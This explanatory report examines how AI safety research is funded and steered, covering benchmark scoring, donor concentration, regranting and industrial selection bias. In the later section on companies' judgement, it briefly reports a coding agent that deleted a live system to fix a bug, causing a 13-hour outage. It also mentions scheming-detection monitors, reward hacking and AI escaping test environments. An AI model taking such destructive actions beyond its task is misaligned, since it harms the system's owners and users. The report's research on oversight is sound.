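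A model can also get a good score without telling safe from unsafe. In R-Judge, a benchmark for AI agents, a model reads records of agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. Combining these two rates gives an F1, the benchmark's main score, of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527)). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

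They also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. It may have come first on AgentHarm because it was too weak to finish the harmful tasks, since the score measures how much of a task a model completes, not whether it refuses.

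Even a sound score may be a poor measure of harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only risks their designers already knew about. Most (79%) relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure is and how often people make each kind of request. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. After adjusting for how often such requests occur in real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimated about 1 unsafe response per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate or toxicity.

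Benchmarks also measure models, not research groups. To pay a nonprofit by results, a donor would have to know how much of a model's improvement came from that nonprofit's work. A group that studies how companies decide to release models has no benchmark. Donors therefore rely mostly on expert judgement.

### Slow feedback and few closures

Judgement improves with feedback, but feedback on safety research takes years. In late 2023, four people who give away other donors' money through Manifund gave a total of $143,200 to Timaeus, a group with a new approach to interpretability. This was the group's first funding. Jesse's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, which describes itself as a set of low-confidence opinions, counts this among Manifund's best grants and credits it with speeding up the research by months. In May 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment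 team founded a much larger nonprofit, according to Built In Charlotte's company directory entry *Resolution*, and it soon had $160 million.

The Timaeus grant took more than two years to look like a success. Even now, the main evidence is that another funder thought highly of the people involved, which does not show that they have reduced any risk.

Feedback comes faster for research tools, because funders can see whether other researchers use them. Neuronpedia, which supports interpretability research, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund's website. According to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later used it. But this feedback favours work that companies find useful, so it doesn't help funders judge research that companies would rather not see.

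Nonprofits close when their money runs out, which may have little to do with the quality of their research. In June 2025, Apart Research, which gives newcomers hands-on experience of safety research, was about to run out of funding. It raised $135,000 through Manifund, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. Funders also close for reasons unrelated to research quality. The Long-Term Future Fund, once a major source of small safety grants, closed in August 2026, and its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

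New groups face much more competition for funding than established ones. According to Manifund, its grantmaking.ai initiative funded 33 of 581 applications in 2026, or about 6%. Donors choose among new groups when they have the least evidence about them. Once a group is established, the rapid growth in funding probably makes it easier to survive with mediocre results, although nobody seems to have measured how often weak groups close.

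### Few buyers

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money that the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025, and its expected share for 2026 is about 54%. These shares are rough, but Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million for AI safety, security and field-building would still put its 2025 share at about 69%. Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to this AI work in 2026, excluding biosecurity. In August alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

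Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the buyers' shares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized buyers that would produce the same concentration. By Manifund's figures, that number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3 for 2026.

The number of independent buyers may be lower still, because some donors support several funds. Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient, is also giving $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Tallinn is giving the other $34 million. Both have put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process. A fall in AI company share prices could affect several of these sources at once.

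Very few people make the funding decisions. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. One person could therefore direct more in a year than all but three of the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025.

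This arrangement allows quick funding decisions. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. But an applicant whom Coefficient turns down has few other places to ask for a large sum. And if its grantmakers share a mistaken view of which research matters, there is no rival of similar size to profit from proving them wrong.

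### Competition for staff

Extra funding buys less additional research if it also raises researchers' pay. If a group's salary budget grows by half and salaries rise by a quarter, the group can employ only a fifth more people.

AI companies strongly influence those salaries. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies train the models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at the companies. METR says that hiring excellent researchers and engineers is the main constraint on its work, and that fundraising limits its recruiting, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". By raising pay, companies can thus make independent evaluation more expensive without changing how much they give to nonprofits.

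Coefficient Giving has responded by encouraging its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new nonprofit under Geoffrey Irving that works on aligning superintelligent AI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million in unconditional funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The total is close to the $168 million that Coefficient committed in 2024 to all its work on AI safety, security and field-building.

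Resolution pays well above normal nonprofit and university rates, but it will not match the shares that frontier companies offer. It also plans to spend heavily on computing for AI models that help with reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments. Part of the unconditional money will go to outside alignment researchers and to shared services that the field relies on.

The extra $52 million depends on what Resolution puts into its research, not on the results. That is understandable, because nobody could verify in time that a research programme had made superintelligent AI safer. But it means the largest grant in the field rewards growth, which an organisation can achieve without finding anything useful.

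The grant also shows that a single large donor can fund work that a market might not. In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence that things will go well. Its own approach combines theory with experiments, and it admits that every one of its bets could fail. Few customers would buy such research, but one convinced donor funded it within six weeks of the first conversation.

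The grant's benefit to the field as a whole is harder to estimate. The founders already worked on alignment, for a government institute and a smaller nonprofit, so their previous employers lost some of what Resolution gained. The net benefit depends on how much more the founders can achieve by working together and having more computing power, and on whether the high salaries attract people from AI companies or mainly from other nonprofits.

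### Prizes and payment for finished work

Funders have tried several ways to get some of the benefits of a market without its usual conditions. One is to offer a prize for a specified result. Anyone can try to achieve it, and the donor pays only if someone succeeds. The donor has to define success but does not have to guess who will achieve it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering between $5 million and $20 million to whoever gets frontier AI companies to start inspecting one another under independent supervision. Inspectors would look for security risks, such as an AI system escaping from its test environment, before a model is released. Tallinn will contribute $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to an additional $5 million.

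An inspection is a sensible target for a prize because people can check whether it took place more easily than whether it made anyone safer. But a prize favours people who can afford to work without pay, which small nonprofits usually cannot do. The fund will consider ordinary grants for prospective inspections, which helps but means choosing likely winners after all. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund listed the prize as open, with no deadline.

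Retroactive funding does not require the donor to describe the result in advance. The donor decides what the work was worth after researchers finish it. Judging finished work is easier than judging a proposal, but the payment encourages new research only if people expect more such payments later.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, has tried both retroactive and advance funding. By the end of September 2026, it had awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work and hoped to award over $60,000 more in December. It also gave a total of $132,000 in advance to eight of more than 100 applicants. These sums might supplement a researcher's income, but they are too small to show whether retroactive funding would change what the field works on.

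### Regranting

Regranting uses what individuals know about the people around them. Donors give money to a platform such as Manifund, which divides it among people with expertise in the field, called regrantors, who each choose projects independently. Manifund publishes every grant with the names of the giver and recipient and the regrantor's reasons, so regrantors build a public record. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that it is easier to raise the budgets of regrantors who choose well than to expand a foundation staffed by professional grantmakers.

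A regrantor typically has a budget of at least $100,000 and makes grants of between $5,000 and $50,000, according to Manifund (2025). Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants that 22 regrantors had made to 201 projects by mid-2026. The grants totaled $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400 each. The most popular project in the latest yearly cycle was Forethought, which studies how society should handle superintelligent AI and received $365,000 from five regrantors.

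Timaeus and Neuronpedia are the best evidence that regranting can find good projects early. But Manifund chose these examples itself, and it is hard to know how many of the other 199 projects failed. A fair test would compare all the funded projects with similar ones that regrantors turned down.

The Timaeus grant also shows how regrantors can depend on one another's judgement. Evan Hubinger, the first of four regrantors to fund it, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew things about Hoogland's ability that a foundation would not. Two of the others then gave money partly because Hubinger had, so the four grants were not independent judgements.

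Knowing people well can also lead to favouritism. Publishing the reasons gives readers some chance to spot it. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, the public note disclosed that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The most elaborate imitation of a market is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). The fund asks a group of experts, called recommenders, to estimate how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding. Usually the first dollars are worth more than later ones. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates. The donor makes similar estimates of how much to rely on each recommender, and software then simulates many ways of dividing the money. The donor can adjust the final amounts.

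Suppose a recommender has $800,000 to allocate and values the next dollar at 10 − a for group A and 6 − b for group B, where a and b are the groups' funding in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The best division makes the next dollar equally valuable in both places, so 10 − a = 6 − b. Since a + b = 8, A gets $600,000 and B gets $200,000. Donors in an ideal market would reach the same division, but here it depends entirely on the recommender's estimates.

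Those estimates can differ a great deal. In 2025, the fund used a main panel of six recommenders and two smaller panels, one focused on fairness and the other on freedom. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the main panel recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, a research and training organisation, while the freedom panel recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, the main panel recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom panel $77,000. The panels' different aims probably explain some of these gaps, and a panel has less reason to add money if another has already met the need. Still, an applicant's funding could depend heavily on which panel was interested.

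The process recommended $34.3 million in 2025, more than the $10–20 million the fund had expected. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). About $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. These pledges are one of the few ways to directly address the shortage of buyers, because they reward a nonprofit for finding new ones. The fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists recommendations beyond Tallinn's budget for other donors to use.

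The 2026 round was nearly twice as large, but the money was not divided as planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* listed the main panel as having the largest budget. The freedom panel instead accounted for $31.2 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million, and the main panel for $13.5 million. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged that this had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applicants whom evaluators had recommended did not get their grants through the fund. A formula can make experts' estimates consistent and combine them fairly, but it cannot correct wrong estimates, and donors can still overrule it.

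Lightcone Commons is developing a faster version. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round and wants to hold a round every month. It charges 5% on top of the grants, with 2% going to the evaluators. The fee pays people for difficult work, but because it is a percentage, it rewards them for moving more money rather than for choosing well.

### Safety as a business

The conditions for competition hold much better when a customer buys safety for its own use. A business that pays for software to monitor its AI agents benefits directly when the software stops a costly mistake. The business can compare products fairly quickly and switch suppliers, and a firm whose product fails will lose customers.

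Two firms illustrate what customers buy. Irregular tests AI models and checks the security of frontier AI companies, and also works for governments. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Watertight AI is developing tools to monitor AI agents inside businesses and to detect and correct misalignment and reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

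These services can make AI safer, but their customers pay mainly to protect themselves. A bank will pay to stop its agents from losing money, but it has no more reason than an AI company to fund research that mostly benefits other people. A firm that tests models for their developers also has to keep those developers as customers.

Safety firms can also influence what others consider important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for AI security based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Three of its authors worked for Irregular, including two co-founders who owned shares in the firm. Irregular researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. Another author, who had done the work at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, was a co-founder of Watertight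 AI.

The agenda disclosed that several of its recommendations could expand the market for both firms' products. Standards for top-tier red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Rules on what AI agents may do ranked third for importance, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh.

There are good reasons to take these rankings seriously. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI first for importance, and a free collection of security resources first for cost-effectiveness. Neither is an obvious source of income for the two firms. RAND also gave the disclosure to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' businesses. But review can only catch bias that shows in the finished paper, so it is less likely to reveal an interview question that nobody asked, or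 an omitted line of research that offers no business to anyone.

Charitable funders face a similar conflict when they invest in safety firms, because the value of their shares could depend on the policies they support. Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in companies working on AI and biosecurity by the end of 2027. It now gives its shares in such companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, according to Manifund, so that it has no financial interest in the results of its policy grants.

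## How funders shape which questions get studied

Funders influence research mainly by deciding what to pay for. Nobody can detect this influence from the papers, because it shows only in the studies that were never done.

Funders narrow the range of questions first by listing eligible topics in a call for proposals, and then by choosing among the applicants. Researchers whose topic isn't listed have to look for funding elsewhere or change topic. In one round, the AI Safety Fund picked 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum, which named only the winners. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some topics were rejected more often than others.

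When a grant comes up for renewal, the funder can decide whether to continue it based on what the recipient did with the money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares how technology and tobacco companies fund universities, describes one such decision. Imperial Tobacco had regularly supported an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but withheld the money after law students helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A nonprofit that needs next year's grant to pay its staff might conclude from such a case that it could lose the grant by displeasing its funder.

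Applicants also choose topics by guessing what a funder wants. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two studies, one on misuse and one on whether to deploy a model. She thinks the deployment study would be twice as valuable, but gives it only a 5% chance of winning a company grant, against 20% for the misuse study (these figures are hypothetical). A proposal takes weeks to write, so she submits only one. The misuse proposal has an expected value of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the deployment proposal 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, so she writes about misuse. The company might have been willing to fund the deployment study, but it never sees the proposal. If other applicants reason the same way, the company can truthfully report that hardly anyone proposes such work.

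Authors also choose which questions to address within a single piece of work. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers with ties to the AI industry, argues that such authors may discuss weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences. Checking the argument on the page doesn't show readers which questions the author decided not to raise.

### Industrial selection

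Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, explained how a company can shift a whole field without changing any researcher's mind. It funds researchers whose methods already suit it and does not interfere with their work.

Their main example comes from medicine. In the late 1970s, heart researchers disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and the Harvard group judged them by whether patients survived, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and others judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and researchers who shared his approach, and they published many papers and became influential. When one of these researchers, R. A. Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies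 cancelled his contracts.

The quicker measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies' money arrived, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial.

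Holman and Bruner argued that this outcome needs only three conditions: researchers who disagree about methods, a system that rewards merit, and a company that can choose whom to fund. They tested the idea with a computer model of 20 researchers comparing two options. Option A, giving no drug, succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, giving the company's drug, succeeds 45% of the time.

1. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option they currently think is better. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
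2. Researchers use different methods, so the same drug looks more effective in some people's trials than in others'. The success rates that a researcher observes come from a normal distribution around the true rates, and its variance, σ², represents the diversity of methods.
3. The company funds anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, this means anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. The money pays for extra trials.
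4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer starts with random beliefs but copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.

In the model, company funding makes the group much less likely to settle on option A, even though no researcher adjusts a belief to please the company. More funding makes the problem worse. If everyone uses the same method (σ² = 0), the company has nothing to select.

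Rewarding merit doesn't correct the bias, because the model measures merit by output, and the company has paid for some of that output. Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funded researchers who ran more than 75 trials per round. This made the group even less accurate, because company-backed researchers qualified more easily for the public money as well. The agency improved accuracy considerably when it ignored company-funded trials in choosing whom to support.

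Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows in advance how favourable each researcher's method is, which nobody could know in practice. In their version, the company had to learn this from results. It could still pull researchers away from the right answer, and did so more easily when the researchers' methods were more diverse. They also doubted that a real agency could ignore company-funded work, because researchers often disclose their funding poorly. An agency that gave grants at random would not need to know which work was company-funded, and in their simulations random grants counteracted the bias.

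Both models concern rival methods for answering one question. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that a company can also select researchers by the question they study. None of these researchers needs to use a bad method, and the field may reach no false conclusions, but it will know little about the questions the company did not fund.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 equally able safety groups each publish one paper a year. Half study misuse, and the other half study whether to deploy a model at all. A company then funds only the misuse groups, which doubles their output. The misuse groups now publish 100 of the field's 150 papers, or 67%.

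If employers then fill posts in proportion to published work, about 67 of the next 100 groups will study misuse. The company still doubles those groups' output, so they publish about 133 papers, while the other 33 groups publish 33. Misuse now accounts for 80% of papers, although nobody has altered a result or hired a weaker candidate.

The ratio of misuse papers to deployment papers doubles each round, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1. After n rounds, misuse papers make up 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1) of the two combined, or 89% in the third round and 94% in the fourth. Real fields change more slowly because most people keep their jobs. If only one post in ten is refilled each round, the misuse share reaches 79% after about ten rounds of hiring.

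A charity could make the imbalance better or worse. Suppose that in the first year it can pay for 50 extra papers.

| How the charity chooses | Misuse papers | Deployment papers | Share on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charity | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Funds the groups with the most papers | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Ignores company-funded papers, or draws lots | 125 | 75 | 63% |
| Funds only deployment research | 100 | 100 | 50% |

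Backing the groups with the best records adds to the company's influence here. Drawing lots helps a little (the table shows the average result). To restore the original balance, the charity must decide for itself that the neglected subject deserves more attention and deliberately choose it.

### Research that draws attention away from the product

Technology companies have used selective funding much as older industries have, according to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Outside research looks more legitimate than a company's own, and a company that chooses whom to fund keeps some control over what outsiders study. The chosen researchers also get money and data that their peers lack. Some later become journal editors and reviewers and help decide whose work gets published.

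A company whose product causes harm can also pay for good research on other causes of that harm. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share research that is accurate, and often high quality, but still misleading on important matters. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds spent more than $45 million on studies of factors such as genetics, stress, personality and environmental toxins, according to the History News Network. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Both lines of research could be useful to doctors, but they also drew attention away from cigarettes and sugary drinks as causes of disease.

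Bak-Coleman and colleagues give examples from social media. In one study, Facebook argued that its users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. These labels may work, but researchers who study them are treating misinformation as a problem of users' behaviour and leaving aside how the platform decides what to show.

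The closest parallel in AI safety would be to study criminal misuse of a model but neglect the harm it does in ordinary use. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), AI companies' occasional disclosures about risk focus almost entirely on malicious use. Misuse is a serious danger, though, and it would be unfair to dismiss all research on it as a distraction. A better test is whether a company that funds misuse research also funds research on the harm its products cause when customers use them as intended.

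Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their examples, mostly from social media, to illustrate these practices, so the examples can't show how common the practices are in AI safety. They also do not want companies and universities to stop working together, because companies can provide data that researchers could not otherwise get.

### Companies' share of AI research

The older evidence concerns universities. Abdalla and Abdalla studied the funding of computer scientists in permanent or tenure-track research posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. The figure rose to 84% when they also counted past jobs at the companies, including internships, and company money for graduate study. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, the same two figures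 were 58% (19 of 33) and 97% (32 of 33).

Companies do not seem to have singled out people who study ethics. Of the 83 AI researchers with known funding, 48 had received direct company money, the same 58% share as among those who study ethics. Another 118 computer scientists gave too little information about funding on their websites, and if none of them had company money, the overall figure would fall from 52% to 29%. A small award from years ago also counts as much as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that such elite universities may not be typical, and they did not claim that the companies were trying to influence anyone. Tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when lawsuits exposed their internal documents.

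Some academics objected to Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco. Reviewers at one conference rejected their paper as "conspiratorial", according to the New Statesman (2021). Other academics told them that peer review was enough protection, but reviewers can judge only the papers they receive. The New Statesman also reported on a leaked document that showed Google planned to use "academic allies" to oppose European Commission proposals. The document is evidence of intent, but only for one company in one political dispute.

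Companies have become much more involved in AI research since 2000. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson that traces this change. At leading AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did.

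A company co-author on a paper doesn't show that the company chose the question. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledged that industry had given researchers valuable free tools, such as PyTorch. But they argued that companies that dominate applied work in AI also influence basic research, because the same models are often used for both. As a result, they did not think the two kinds of research could be neatly divided between companies and universities.

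Strauss and colleagues came closer to measuring which questions get studied. They used an AI model to help sort 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed systems, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

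However, the figure for university papers was only 6%. Company priorities can't fully explain a gap that is nearly as large at universities. Part of the reason may be that companies hold the records of how people use their systems, which outsiders would need for such research. Strauss and colleagues may also have missed some papers because they searched for these topics by keyword in titles and abstracts.

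Companies' choices may still influence what others study. Based on the same study's figures, company papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. Newcomers looking for a promising subject are therefore more likely to come across one that a company chose.

### What company-linked funders have asked for

Funders with close ties to AI companies have published enough about their priorities to allow a rough comparison. The AI Safety Fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and AI-generated content. Zaremba described the OpenAI Foundation's four resilience areas as preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. The priorities OpenAI lists for its fellowship include safety evaluation, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving methods,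 and high-severity misuse.

| Topic | AI Safety Fund calls | OpenAI Foundation resilience areas | OpenAI fellowship priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | Named | Named | Probably, under misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Probably, under misuse |
| Evaluating models or agents | Named | Under model safety | Named |
| Synthetic content | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Effects on young people | Not named | Named | Not named |
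| Whether to pause development | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Legal liability for harm | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| A company's own conduct | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The titles of the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects do not mention pauses, liability or company conduct either. The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to funding work on these topics, because its model safety area includes public systems to verify that companies deploy models safely and independent institutions to evaluate those models. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, electrical codes and independent testing, and recalls that some cities first debated whether to abandon electricity altogether. The Foundation's areas could include work on codes and testing for AI, but none of them covers whether to abandon AI.

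A topic's absence from a call does not prove that the funder wanted to avoid it. A fund of about $10 million can't cover everything, OpenAI's list is open-ended, and the Foundation plans to add more areas. Liability is mainly a subject for lawyers, and a technical fund may not have the expertise to judge their proposals.

Casper and colleagues argue that researchers can neglect a problem simply because it is hard to measure, and give the example of bias in language models. Developers can easily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group and train it to stop making them, but subtler bias in its choice of words often remains. OpenAI said it was especially interested in "empirically grounded" and "technically strong" research. A new benchmark would fit that description more easily than a history of how companies decided to release their models, even if OpenAI had no objection to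 such a history.

Some of the funded work could embarrass the companies that paid for it. The AI Safety Fund supported Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or secretly pursue their own goals. The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people could reveal harm from chatbots like OpenAI's. Funders who only wanted to blame criminals would have no reason to support either project.

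The topics missing from company-funded research are ones where a finding could cost a company money. If other funders do not fund research on them, the public will know less about them, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Are companies the best judges?

Companies have a good argument for setting research priorities themselves. They can test models months before outsiders see them, and they hold the usage logs and incident reports, so they may be the first to know which technical problems are urgent. A charity without that information might pay for years of work on a weakness that newer models no longer have.

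An uneven split between subjects may be the best one. Suppose x papers on misuse are worth 2√x and x papers on deployment are worth √x. The best division of any budget then puts 80% into misuse, which is the share the misuse groups reached in the second round of the example above. But selection would have produced that share whatever the two subjects were worth, and would have raised it to 89% in the next round.

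Companies' inside knowledge is also much more useful for some questions than for others. It helps them see how a model fails, but it doesn't make them better judges of whether they should pay for the damage it causes.

Even on technical questions, outsiders may notice gaps that companies have left. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that safety work concentrates on testing models in the laboratory and does too little to monitor them in use. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted a live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues judged lasting funding from outside the industry to be the most effective structural step towards independent monitoring, although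 they based this on interviews and did not compare funding sources.

Philanthropic funders steer research too, because industrial selection requires only a funder with a preference and enough money. If Coefficient Giving's grantmakers prefer certain topics, applicants will learn to propose them. Even the study by Strauss and colleagues, which criticises companies' priorities, received money from three foundations, one of which also supported the AI Safety Fund.

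A charity with no AI product of its own can more easily fund research that might support delaying one. It can also fund scrutiny of AI companies, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund hopes to do with its inspection prize. But a charity can overlook an important question as easily as a company can.

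## Whether company money changes findings and quality

Funding can affect a study's findings as well as its choice of question. The best evidence comes from medicine. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid, and many trials address nearly the same question, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with others. AI safety studies are harder to compare this way because their questions and methods vary so much.

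### Drug and device trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international nonprofit that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as the others to have results that favoured the product (a risk ratio of 1.27).

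| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other trials | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the trial's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

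If 60 of every 100 independent trials favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The evidence on harm is too limited to show a difference in either direction.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Reviewers of medical trials check for a standard list of weaknesses, such as assigning patients to treatments in a faulty way or failing to follow patients up. Sponsored trials were no worse than others on most of these points, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks do not detect.

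One possible explanation is that companies usually pay for a large trial only after a drug has done well in smaller ones, so their trials should succeed more often even if everyone involved is honest. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials matched their own results less often. If the two agree in 90 of every 100 independent trials, a ratio of 0.83 means they agree in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. The ratio comes from only six papers, and Cochrane rated its evidence on conclusions as low quality and its evidence on results as moderate. Still, it is a good reason to read a sponsored paper's results before its conclusion. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026) gives similar advice to people who write dietary guidelines.

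More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials (80%) that combined industry money with other sources. Publishing the full protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with an available protocol and 84% of those without one.

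Industry-funded studies do not always report more impressive results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Favourable conclusions were still more common in the sponsored studies (18 of 19) than in the others (21 of 28), although that difference could be due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if its drug works, which may be why the industry-funded animal studies found smaller benefits. AI companies have a similar interest in accurate tests before a release.

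### Reviews of the evidence

Writing a literature review involves deciding which studies to include and how much weight to give them, so the writer's judgement matters more than in a single trial. Some of the largest gaps between industry-linked and other authors are in reviews.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews, from 1980 to 1995, of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reported that the industry-linked reviews were 88 times more likely to reach this conclusion, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The raw odds were 29 to 2 for the industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94. In terms of probability, the industry-linked reviews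 were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* explains that only authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted a review's conclusion, while the quality of its methods, peer review, the illnesses it covered and its year of publication did not.

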